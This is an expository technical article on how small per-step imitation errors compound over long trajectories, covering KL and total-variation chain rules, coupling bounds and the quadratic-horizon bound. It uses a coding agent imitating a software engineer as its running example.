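# How Small Imitation Errors Add Up over Long Trajectories

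## Imitators, trajectories and the quantities to be compared

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone else performing it. The learner sees no score or reward, only the recordings, and it aims to act the same way. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) list helicopter flight, self-driving vehicles, navigation and game playing among the applications, and treat training language models on text as a further case.

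The standing worry about the method is compounding error: a learner that departs slightly from its teacher at each step can drift, over a long trajectory, into situations the recordings never covered, copy less well there, and so drift further. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that this fundamentally limits models that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. How far they are right depends a good deal on which quantity "error" refers to, and the literature uses several that are easy to confuse.

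### An engineer and a coding agent

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) calls the person or system that supplies the recordings the *demonstrator* and the learner the *imitator*. Suppose the demonstrator is a software engineer and the imitator is a language-model agent trained on logs of her work. A session starts with a task, such as fixing a login page that rejects valid passwords. She then makes about 300 tool calls to open files, edit them, run tests and read server logs. After each call the computer returns some output, and she chooses the next call based on everything so far.

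The *history* is all the observations and actions so far in a session. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after a given history. The engineer has a policy even though nobody has written it down, and the logs are samples from it. The full sequence of observations and actions in one session is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, T. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but Foster and colleagues stress that their demonstrator can follow any policy, good or bad, so an imitator can match even a careless engineer perfectly.

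An error rate per step means little unless we know what counts as a step. If a tool call consists of 40 tokens, a session of 300 tool calls has a horizon of 300 in tool calls and 12,000 in tokens. An agent that slips once in a thousand steps then makes an average of 0.3 slips per session if a step is a tool call, and 12 if a step is a token.

### The probability of a whole session

Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $h_t$ for the history up to and including $o_t$. Two parties take turns in producing a trajectory $\tau$. The environment (the repository, the test server, the users) supplies each observation, and the policy supplies each action. The probability of the whole trajectory under the engineer's policy $\pi^*$ is therefore a product of both kinds of term:

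$$P(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where the first environment term is just the probability of the opening task. The imitator's policy $\hat\pi$ gives a second distribution, $Q$, by the same formula with $\hat\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$. The environment terms are the same in both, so they cancel when one divides, as Rohatgi and colleagues use in their analysis:

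$$\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Because the environment terms cancel, the comparison doesn't require probabilities that nobody can write down, such as the probability that a test suite prints a given error message. The cancellation assumes that the environment responds only to the history. If colleagues treat a request differently because they know a machine sent it, the environment terms also differ, and the formula fails.

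If an imitator gives each of the engineer's calls 99 percent of the probability that she gave it, then over 300 calls it gives the whole trajectory $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, of the probability she gave it. If each history fixes her next call, the imitator leaves her path at some point in about 95 percent of sessions. If she picks at random among several equivalent commands, the ratio for one trajectory is much less informative, because it can be low for that trajectory and high for others. Comparing the two therefore requires measures that cover all trajectories.

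### Four measures of difference

Four such measures recur in the literature. For two distributions $P$ (the demonstrator's) and $Q$ (the imitator's) over outcomes $x$, the formulas are

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad H^2=\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2,$$

with the fourth, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, obtained by swapping the two distributions in the second. *Total variation* (TV) equals the largest difference in probability that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1. *KL divergence* is an expected log ratio, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. *Forward KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, averages over what the demonstrator does; *reverse KL* averages over what the imitator does. *Squared Hellinger distance* compares square roots of probabilities and runs from 0 to 2 (some textbooks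 halve it).

Suppose that before merging a change, the engineer runs the tests with probability 0.9 and skips them with probability 0.1, while the imitator runs them with probability 0.8 and skips them with probability 0.2. Total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Forward KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), about 0.037 nats. The second column below covers a different choice, whether to delete the production database. The engineer deletes it with probability one in a million, and the imitator with probability one in a thousand.

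| Measure | Skip the tests: 0.1 against 0.2 | Delete the database: 0.000001 against 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.0010 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.037 | 0.0010 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.044 | 0.0059 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.020 | 0.0009 |

By all four measures the second imitator looks far closer to the engineer than the first, but it is a thousand times more likely than she is to delete the database. If the same choice came up independently at each of 300 calls, her chance of deleting it at least once would be about 0.0003 and the imitator's about 0.26. Forward KL barely reflects this difference because it weights each outcome by how often the demonstrator produces it, and she almost never deletes the database. Reverse KL is more sensitive to the difference, but it is still only 0.0059 nats. If her probability were exactly zero, reverse KL would be infinite and forward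 KL would still be about 0.001.

Total variation bounds the change in the probability of any event. KL divergence adds up over the steps of a trajectory by the chain rule. Squared Hellinger distance stays finite even when KL does not, and guarantees for trained imitators usually bound it. Foster and colleagues use the standard inequalities $\mathrm{TV}^2\le H^2\le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$, which the table satisfies (0.01 ≤ 0.02 ≤ 0.2 in its first column).

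KL and total variation are on different scales, which often causes confusion when people quote a "small" divergence. In an exercise from Santana's (2025) *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, an obstacle is present with probability 0.7, and two models estimate that probability as 0.6 and 0.5. From the first model to the second, total variation doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, while forward KL nearly quadruples from 0.022 to 0.082 nats. For outcomes that are not rare, KL grows roughly as the square of the gap, so a per-step KL of 0.0001 can correspond to a per-step total variation of 0.007, which is about seventy times larger.

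### Behaviour cloning and next-token prediction

The simplest way to build an imitator is *behaviour cloning*, which splits the recorded sessions into pairs of a history and the demonstrator's next action, then trains a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the history. The usual training objective is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action actually taken. Santana presents the same expression as a measure of surprise. An event with probability 0.8 has a surprise of about 0.22 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has about 4.61. The loss on a step is therefore high when the model gave the demonstrator's action a low probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all steps and sessions.

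Expected log loss is the demonstrator's own unpredictability (the entropy of her choices) plus the forward KL, so it is not itself a distance from the demonstrator. In the test-skipping example the imitator's expected loss is 0.362 nats. A perfect copy of the engineer would still have a loss of 0.325, and only the remaining 0.037 is imitation error. An evaluator who has only a log loss from held-out sessions cannot separate the two parts. Separating them is easy when the demonstrator is another model whose probabilities are available, as when a developer trains a small model to copy a large one. With a human demonstrator, the evaluator has to estimate her entropy, and even a small error in that estimate can be much larger than the imitation error.

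Language models get their basic training this way, and Foster and colleagues spell out the correspondence. The prompt is the opening observation, each new token is an action, and the history is the text so far. The environment only appends the chosen token, so its terms in the product all equal 1 and the probability of a sequence is the product of the token probabilities. Training a model to predict the next token with log loss is therefore behaviour cloning, with the process that wrote the training text as demonstrator. Theorems about behaviour cloning apply to next-token prediction if the model meets their assumptions.

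The coding agent is an intermediate case between a pure text generator and a robot. Within a tool call, it generates tokens one after another with no input from outside the model. Between calls, a real environment returns results that depend on what the agent did.

### Covariate shift, from an early self-driving van

That dependence causes *covariate shift*, the difference between the situations an imitator saw in training and those it meets when it acts. Researchers ran into it as early as 1988, when Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained the network on 1,200 artificial road scenes rather than on a human driver. A program drew the scenes from varied positions and angles and paired each with the curve that would bring the vehicle back to the road centre. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre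 path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

Pomerleau hoped to train a network on footage of a person driving, but he already saw that it would need examples of how to return to the centre after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. Two years later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reported on a network that learned in about five minutes from a live camera and the steering of the person at the wheel. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the camera never showed the view from anywhere else. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift and rotate each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres off its line or pointed up to 6 degrees away, and to recompute the steering direction for each one. The network then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

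The same paper describes a less famous failure that did not start with a steering mistake. One network was trained on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. When the network drove the van back the other way, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side because the network had come to rely on the ditch more than on the road.

The coding agent can run into a problem like the off-centre view. Suppose that at call 40 it edits the wrong configuration file, which the engineer never did in any recorded session. From call 41 onwards, its history contains an error that she would have noticed or never made, so its accuracy on her histories is not direct evidence of what it will do next. Pomerleau's method is hard to apply here because no simple geometric transformation turns a working repository into a subtly broken one and also gives the right repair. In DAgger, a more general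 remedy, the demonstrator says what to do in situations that the imitator itself has reached. Interpreting any per-step error therefore requires knowing whose histories it was averaged over.

### Three questions about one agent

The first of three separate questions is how different the two trajectory distributions are. Total variation between $P$ and $Q$ measures this difference, and it can be large even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, if the agent names new variables in a style the engineer never uses, an observer can tell the two apart in almost every session, so total variation is close to 1.

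Another quantity is the imitator's extra cost. Let a cost function assign each trajectory a number between 0 and R, for instance minutes of wasted work. The extra cost is the imitator's expected cost minus the demonstrator's (negative if the imitator does better). It is at most R times the total variation, because the trajectories that $Q$ makes more likely than $P$ gain a total probability equal to the total variation, and each costs at most R. With R = 300 minutes and a total variation of 0.05, the extra cost is at most 15 minutes per session. Rohatgi and colleagues give the matching statement for reward. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the state records the full history, the loss under the worst possible reward function equals the total variation. So the bound cannot be improved without knowing something about the costs. Foster and colleagues point out that much of the older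 literature lets every step contribute up to 1, so R can be as large as T. Part of the apparent penalty for long horizons then comes only from the larger maximum total cost.

The last quantity is the probability of one particular disaster. This is the expected value of a cost function equal to 1 on trajectories that contain the disaster and 0 on the rest, so the same bound applies. The imitator's probability is at most the demonstrator's plus the total variation. This bound is often useless for rare events, where a useful answer requires information about the event itself. If the engineer's chance of deleting the database in a session is 0.0003 and the total variation is 0.05, the imitator's chance may be anything from 0 to 0.0503. For the variable-naming agent, the total variation is near 1, so even a near-certain disaster is consistent with the bound, though the agent may be exactly as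 safe as the engineer.

To judge a long run, an evaluator must first establish what counts as a step, how error is measured and on which histories it was measured. The evaluator then adds the per-step errors over the whole horizon and converts the sum into a loss in performance or the probability of a named event. Each stage rests on assumptions about the imitator's training and the environment, so the evaluator checks them before relying on the number, and then asks what corrections on the imitator's own trajectories would change. It makes sense to estimate the chance of a disaster over a million steps only after this work, since the run may never reset and a single bad action may be enough to cause one.

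## Adding per-step divergence over a trajectory

An evaluator typically measures error one step at a time but wants to know the error over a run of 300 steps, or a million. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two trajectory distributions exactly equals the sum of the KL divergences at each step, as long as each step's divergence is averaged over the right histories. Most practical problems come from that condition.

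### The chain rule, line by line

Forward trajectory KL is the expected log ratio of $P$ to $Q$ over trajectories that the demonstrator produces. It breaks up as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)&=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\right]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[\ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}\right]\\
&=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}\right]\\
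&=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the environment terms cancel. The third line writes the log of a product as a sum of logs and takes the expectation of each term. Expectations add even when the terms depend on one another, so errors at different steps need not be independent. The last line takes the average in two stages. For a fixed history $h_t$, the demonstrator draws the next action from $\pi^*$, and the average log ratio over that draw is by definition the KL between the two policies at that history. We then average this KL over the histories the demonstrator reaches at step $t$.

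If κ is the per-step KL averaged over all T steps and over the demonstrator's histories, the forward trajectory KL is exactly Tκ. Sessions of different lengths fit the same formula if ending the session counts as an action, as the end-of-text token does in a language model.

For the reverse direction, draw the trajectories from the imitator and repeat the same steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

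The ratio is now inverted, and the histories come from the imitator. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) use both sums in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the second sum for an agent that earns reward and is penalized for departing from a default policy.

A two-step session is enough to show the difference. The engineer runs the tests with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.8, as before. Each then decides whether to merge the change. After running the tests, the engineer merges with probability 0.95 and the imitator with probability 0.9. After skipping them, the engineer is more cautious and merges with probability 0.5, while the imitator still merges with probability 0.9.

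| Contribution, in nats | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Running or skipping the tests | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Merging after running them | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Merging after skipping them | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Whole session | 0.103 | 0.135 |

Computing either KL directly from the probabilities of the four possible sessions gives the same totals. The imitator's one serious fault is merging after skipped tests. It skips tests twice as often as she does, so the fault has a weight of 0.2 in the reverse sum and 0.1 in the forward sum.

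The derivation also assumes that the engineer acts only on what the logs record. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, calls this behaviour sufficiency. Suppose a colleague tells her whether the server is up, and the logs don't record this. The server is up half the time, and she deploys only then. In the logs, she deploys half the time and every deployment succeeds. An imitator that deploys at random half the time matches her action probabilities exactly, so the per-step KL is zero, yet half its deployments fail. The environment terms no longer cancel, because her choice to deploy depended on whether the server was up.

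### What recorded sessions can measure

Held-out demonstrations supply histories drawn from $P$, so an evaluator can use them to estimate only the forward sum. Estimating the reverse sum requires histories from the imitator's own runs and the probability that the demonstrator would have given each action there. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that methods that minimise reverse KL are hard to build because nobody can evaluate the expert's log-probabilities. Ke and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an interactive expert whom the learner can query in any situation. That is still a strong assumption for a human expert, who can answer with an action but hardly with a calibrated probability.

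If κ stays constant, the forward sum grows linearly with T. Covariate shift adds no further term, even though an imitator may behave far worse once it has left the demonstrator's path. Take the coding agent that edits the wrong configuration file at call 40. The sum counts this error at that call, as probability the imitator took away from the engineer's actual calls. The term for call 41 averages over sessions in which she made all the earlier calls herself, so it excludes the aftermath of the wrong edit. The session already counts as different from hers. Forward KL therefore limits how often the imitator leaves her path but does not measure what happens afterwards. The chain rule does not guarantee that κ stays constant as histories get longer, which is an empirical question.

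*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets the total in terms of an observer who watches a run and tries to tell which of two policies produced it. The trajectory KL is the expected amount of evidence for the policy in the first position when that policy did produce the run. At a forward total of 0.103 nats, a typical session by the engineer raises the odds that she produced it by about 11 percent. At 10 nats, it multiplies those odds by about 22,000.

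### Total variation adds by a coupling argument

Total variation has no exact chain rule, but over T steps it is at most T times the per-step average ε. The proof runs the two policies side by side on shared randomness. This is a *coupling*, a way of drawing jointly from two distributions so that each draw, taken alone, still follows its own distribution.

A single random number between 0 and 1 can decide whether the engineer and the imitator each run the tests. If it is below 0.8, both run them; between 0.8 and 0.9, only the engineer does; above 0.9, neither does. This coupling gives each of them the right probability of running the tests, and their choices differ one time in ten, which equals the total variation. *MINT* (2026) states the general lemma that under any coupling the probability of a difference is at least the total variation, and that a *maximal coupling* attains this bound.

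Now run both policies through a whole session, using a maximal coupling at each step and the same random draws for the environment. Until they first differ they share one history, so the environment returns the same output to both. Writing $\mathrm{TV}(h_t)$ for the total variation between the two policies at history $h_t$,

$$\Pr(\text{first difference at }t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{no difference before }t\}\,\mathrm{TV}(h_t)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim P}\big[\mathrm{TV}(h_t)\big].$$

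The inequality comes from dropping the indicator, which can only enlarge the average. A first difference can happen only once, so the probabilities add, and the chance that the two sessions differ anywhere is at most Tε. The coupling lemma, applied now to whole trajectories, gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le T\varepsilon.$$

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses this proof to compare a real environment with a learned simulation of it under a fixed policy; here the environment is fixed and the policies differ. Because both runs share the same history, we can average over either party's histories. In the two-step session, the bound is 0.185 on the engineer's histories and 0.22 on the imitator's, while the true total variation is 0.165. Ke and colleagues derive the bound on the imitator's histories differently, by switching from one policy to the other a step at a time and adding up the changes with the triangle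 inequality.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) describes the coupling as setting the same random seed for both policies. If the total variation is at most ε at every history, not just on average, the paper's bound on the probability that the runs differ within T steps is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$, which is slightly tighter than Tε. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.26 over 300 steps, compared with 0.30 for Tε. Over 1,000 steps it is 0.63, while Tε reaches 1 and is no longer informative.

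An evaluator who has κ rather than ε should add the KL over all steps first and then convert the sum to total variation. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If κ is 0.0001 per token, the trajectory KL over 4,096 tokens is about 0.41 nats, so the total variation is at most about 0.45. Converting each token first gives an ε of up to 0.0071, which adds up to 29 over 4,096 tokens. That bound is useless because total variation can't exceed 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines both routes, because Pinsker's inequality is loose when the divergence is concentrated on a few tokens. It is also loose when the demonstrator has only one possible action at each history. As *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) notes, per-step total variation is then no larger than per-step KL. With a κ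 of 0.0001 over 300 steps, simple addition then limits the total variation to 0.03, whereas Pinsker's inequality limits it only to 0.12.

### Choosing a direction, a unit and an average

The direction of KL determines which mistakes count heavily. Ke and colleagues use demonstrators who avoid a tree by steering left or right with equal probability, and an imitator whose steering angles must follow a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. Forward KL penalises the imitator severely for neglecting either side, so the best fit aims between them and often hits the tree. Reverse KL penalises it for steering where the demonstrators rarely steer, so the best fit picks one side. The two directions favour different fits because the imitator is restricted; one that could represent both turns could make both divergences zero. An evaluator worried about acts the demonstrator avoids would want the reverse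 sum, but recorded demonstrations provide an estimate of the forward sum.

The trajectory KL is the same whether a step is a token or a tool call, as long as κ and the number of steps use the same unit. Suppose each tool call writes 500 tokens and κ is 0.0001 nats per token. By the chain rule, the KL per call is 500κ, or 0.05 nats. A session of 300 calls then has a trajectory KL of 15 nats, whether we count 300 steps of 0.05 or 150,000 steps of 0.0001. Multiplying the per-token κ by the number of calls would give 0.03 nats and understate the total 500-fold. For total variation, the same conversion gives only an upper bound. The total variation for a call is at most 500 times the average for a token, and it may be much smaller.

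The total can change if the evaluator merges actions that have the same effect, such as two shell commands that delete the same file. Ke and colleagues prove a general lemma that discarding detail in this way cannot increase a divergence of this kind. The merged divergence is hard to compute because the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of every token string that would have the same effect.

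An average can hide large differences in rare situations. Li and colleagues prove that no function of the trajectory total can limit the worst per-token KL. In their example, the two policies differ by 1 nat in one context, which comes up with probability $p$, and are identical everywhere else. The trajectory total is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small while the worst case stays at 1. A worst-case κ would give a stronger guarantee, because it limits the per-step KL on every history, so the sum is at most T times κ whichever policy generates the histories. However, no test set can establish a worst-case κ. Schulman and colleagues had the same problem when limiting how far a policy moves in one round of training. Their theory required a limit at every state, but they judged so many constraints impractical and used the average as a heuristic instead, with similar results in their experiments.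 Cohen and colleagues use an intermediate definition that takes the worst case over everything the environment might return and averages over the actions. It covers an unlucky server error, but still gives almost no weight to an action that the first policy almost never takes.

### Estimating κ from a model and from a person

When the demonstrator is another language model, an evaluator can read its probabilities directly. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) start with the obvious method, which is to sample texts from the first model, compute the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each text, and average the results. This estimate is correct on average, but it varies a lot between samples and can be negative, although a KL divergence never is. Their improved method follows the last line of the chain rule. At each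 position of each sampled text, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds up the results. This removes the variation that comes from sampling the next token at each position, so the only variation left comes from which histories were sampled.

Amini and colleagues prove that the new estimator's variance is never larger than the simple method's. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, the new estimator gave the most stable results of those they tried. A widely used alternative, which guarantees a non-negative estimate, could have unbounded variance.

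The same weights give slightly different probabilities in the software that generates text and in the software that trains the model, for reasons Li and colleagues list. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token and shift a token's probability a great deal. When κ is very small, the evaluator should compute the teacher's probabilities with the software that produced the demonstrations, or some of the measured divergence will be an artefact of the software mismatch.

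Estimating κ is much harder with a human demonstrator, because held-out log loss gives only the sum of κ and the entropy of her actions. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) gives the same decomposition for whole trajectories, summed over the steps. Nobody knows the entropy of an engineer's actions, and logs provide little help in estimating it because a long history almost never occurs twice. We can't put her back in the same situation a hundred times and count what she does, and asking a hundred engineers would instead measure how much engineers vary.

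The evaluator also can't estimate the entropy precisely enough. To certify a forward total below 1 nat over a million steps, κ must be below a millionth of a nat, so the evaluator would need to know the entropy to about that accuracy. An error of 0.01 nats per step in the entropy estimate would add up to 10,000 nats over the run.

Held-out loss is still useful. With discrete actions entropy cannot be negative, so the loss is an upper limit on κ, though in the test-skipping example the limit is ten times too high. The entropy also cancels when one compares two imitators on the same logs, so the difference in their losses estimates the difference in their κ. A developer can therefore learn which agent is closer to the engineer, but not how close either is. If the history fully determines the demonstrator's action, as with a scripted controller, the entropy is zero and the log loss is the KL.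 In practice, a model may give zero probability to something the demonstrator does, which Rohatgi and colleagues mention as the trivial failure of log loss. One such action makes the whole sum infinite, however good the model is elsewhere.

### A million word choices and one forbidden act

Even a perfectly measured trajectory KL leaves out much of what an evaluator cares about. Consider two imitators, each over a million steps. The first makes a million harmless word choices, say between "start" and "begin". The demonstrator picks each word half the time and the imitator picks "start" 60 percent of the time. The forward KL per choice is

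$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.0204\text{ nats},$$

which adds up to some 20,400 nats.

The second imitator copies the demonstrator in everything except that at each step, with probability one in a million, it does something she never does, such as deleting the production database. Each of her own actions keeps 0.999999 of its probability, so the forward KL per step is $-\ln(0.999999)$, or about a millionth of a nat. Over a million steps this comes to about 1 nat. The probability that the imitator deletes the database at least once is

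$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63.$$

| Over a million steps | Word choices | Forbidden act |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 20,400 | 1.0 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 20,100 | infinite |
| Total variation | almost 1 | 0.63 |
| Chance of the forbidden act | 0 | 0.63 |

The second imitator's forward KL is 20,000 times smaller, so forward KL ranks the two in the wrong order, as does total variation. Reverse KL correctly ranks the second imitator as worse because it is infinite there, but it would also be infinite if the chance per step were one in a trillion, which would make the act very unlikely over the whole run.

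Held-out demonstrations provide almost no evidence about whether an imitator will commit the forbidden act. The database survives throughout a million steps of the engineer's logs, as it would with a perfect copy of her, and the logs favour the perfect copy over the dangerous imitator by a factor of only $e$, or about 2.7 to 1. For the imitator that differs in its word choices, 300 logged examples would typically favour the perfect copy by more than 400 to 1. Log loss responds to both imitators in proportion to this evidence, regardless of how much harm an act does.

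Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect imitators like the second one. In a new situation, an imitator that predicts the demonstrator by Bayesian reasoning cannot rule out every act she would never commit, so it must give some of them meaningful probability. Training such an imitator can be expected to make only the forward KL small. They also show, with an example much like this one, that an agent's KL from the demonstrator can be infinite even when the agent stays within an arbitrarily small KL of the imitator and the imitator stays within the same small KL of the demonstrator.

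Merging actions that have the same effect would help with half of the problem. If "start" and "begin" count as the same action, the total divergence falls by 20,400 nats. The single nat from the deleted database remains, because none of the engineer's actions has that effect.

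## From a small error rate to a cost that grows with the square of the horizon

The coupling argument limits how often an imitator leaves the demonstrator's path, but not how much cost it incurs afterwards. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) assumed the worst case after the imitator leaves the path and showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon, which is the best-known result on compounding error.

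### The bound and its proof

Suppose the demonstrator takes one definite action in every situation and each step costs between 0 and 1, so a whole run costs at most T. Let ε be the probability that the imitator picks a different action, averaged over all T steps and over the situations the demonstrator reaches. If J is the expected total cost of a run, the theorem is

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

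*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extends the quadratic bound to stochastic demonstrators, measuring error by total variation. It also caps the extra cost at T, the most any run can cost.

The proof has two moves. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the error rate at step $i$. By the coupling argument, the chance that the imitator has left the demonstrator's path by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$, which is $t\varepsilon$ if the rate is the same at every step. The second move is to charge for the departure. Before it, the two pay the same, and after it the imitator pays at most 1 more per step. So

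$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i=\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i\le T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i=T^2\varepsilon.$$

The middle expression is the same total, grouped by when each mistake happens instead of by affected step. A mistake at step $i$ can spoil that step and the $T-i$ steps after it. If the error rate is a constant ε, the sum is εT(T+1)/2, about half of T²ε.

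### A track with a ditch

A simple example shows that the bound is realistic in the worst case. A vehicle follows a narrow track with a ditch beside it. The demonstrator never leaves the track. The imitator steers wrongly with probability ε at each step, and once in the ditch it stays there (an *absorbing* state). Steps on the track cost nothing and steps in the ditch cost 1. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$, so the expected cost is

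$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)=T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the expected cost is about 48. It would be 0.1 if somebody put the vehicle back on the track after every mistake. In the table, ε stays at 0.0001 and the horizon varies.

| Steps | Cost if each mistake lasts one step | Cost with the ditch | Chance of ending in the ditch |
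|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3,679 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 90,001 | almost 1 |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the ditch cost by 96, close to the 100 that exactly quadratic growth would give. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 multiplies it by only 24, because most runs already end in the ditch and the cost can't exceed T. The cost therefore grows roughly with the square of T only when T is small compared with 1/ε. Roughly linear growth over very long runs may only mean that almost every run has already failed.

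At 1,000 steps the theorem allows a cost of 100, about twice what the ditch produces, and the difference comes from when the mistakes happen. Suppose the only hard part of the track is a bend at the first step, which the imitator misses 10 percent of the time. Its average error rate is still 0.0001, but its expected cost is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is exactly T²ε. If the bend is at the last step, the expected cost is 0.1. An evaluator who knows only the average error rate can't tell these cases apart. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the expected cost in Ross and Bagnell's own example as $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$. An imitator would have this expected cost if it went wrong at the start with probability εT and incurred a cost of 1 at every step from then on.

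The square doesn't require a physical environment. Ross and colleagues also quote a 2006 result by Kääriäinen about predicting the next item in a sequence, where the predictor trains on correct previous items but at test time has to build on its own. His formula for the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac T2-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12,$$

which comes to about 47 for the same T and ε. Over very long sequences it levels off at half the items, as it would if one slip made all later items wrong and the next slip made them right again.

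### Accumulated cost and single events

One factor of T counts the steps at which the imitator can leave the path, and the other counts the later steps on which it continues to lose reward. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, trace both factors for runs without a fixed end, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^k$ and 1/(1−γ) replaces T as the horizon. Errors in the choice of action add up to an error in how often the imitator visits each state. That error adds up again in the total reward, so the bound on the loss is proportional to ε/(1−γ)².

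An example in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that neither factor can be removed in general. A single choice at the start leads permanently to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives −1. The demonstrator picks the good state 90 percent of the time and the imitator 85 percent. If γ is 0.999, the starting state accounts for only a thousandth of the discounted time, so the average total variation between their policies is 0.00005. The imitator's expected discounted reward is nevertheless 99.9 lower than the demonstrator's.

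The second factor of T disappears if the cost can be incurred only once. The earlier bounds on extra cost and total variation combine to give RTε, where R is the largest possible total cost. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the bound is T²ε. If the total cost is 1 when the agent ever deletes the production database and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 and the bound is Tε.

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) works this out for tasks that either succeed or fail, such as a robot arm picking up an object. Here ε is the chance of an action that makes success impossible, given no such action earlier. The environment may also ruin the attempt after a good action, with probability at most $c$ per step. The failure rate is then at most T(ε + c). According to the paper, the extra factor of T is missing because Ross and Bagnell's imitator can incur a loss again at every later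 step, while a failed grasp counts as a single loss of 1. It also no longer matters when the mistake happens. The vehicle that misses one bend 10 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of ending in the ditch, wherever the bend is.

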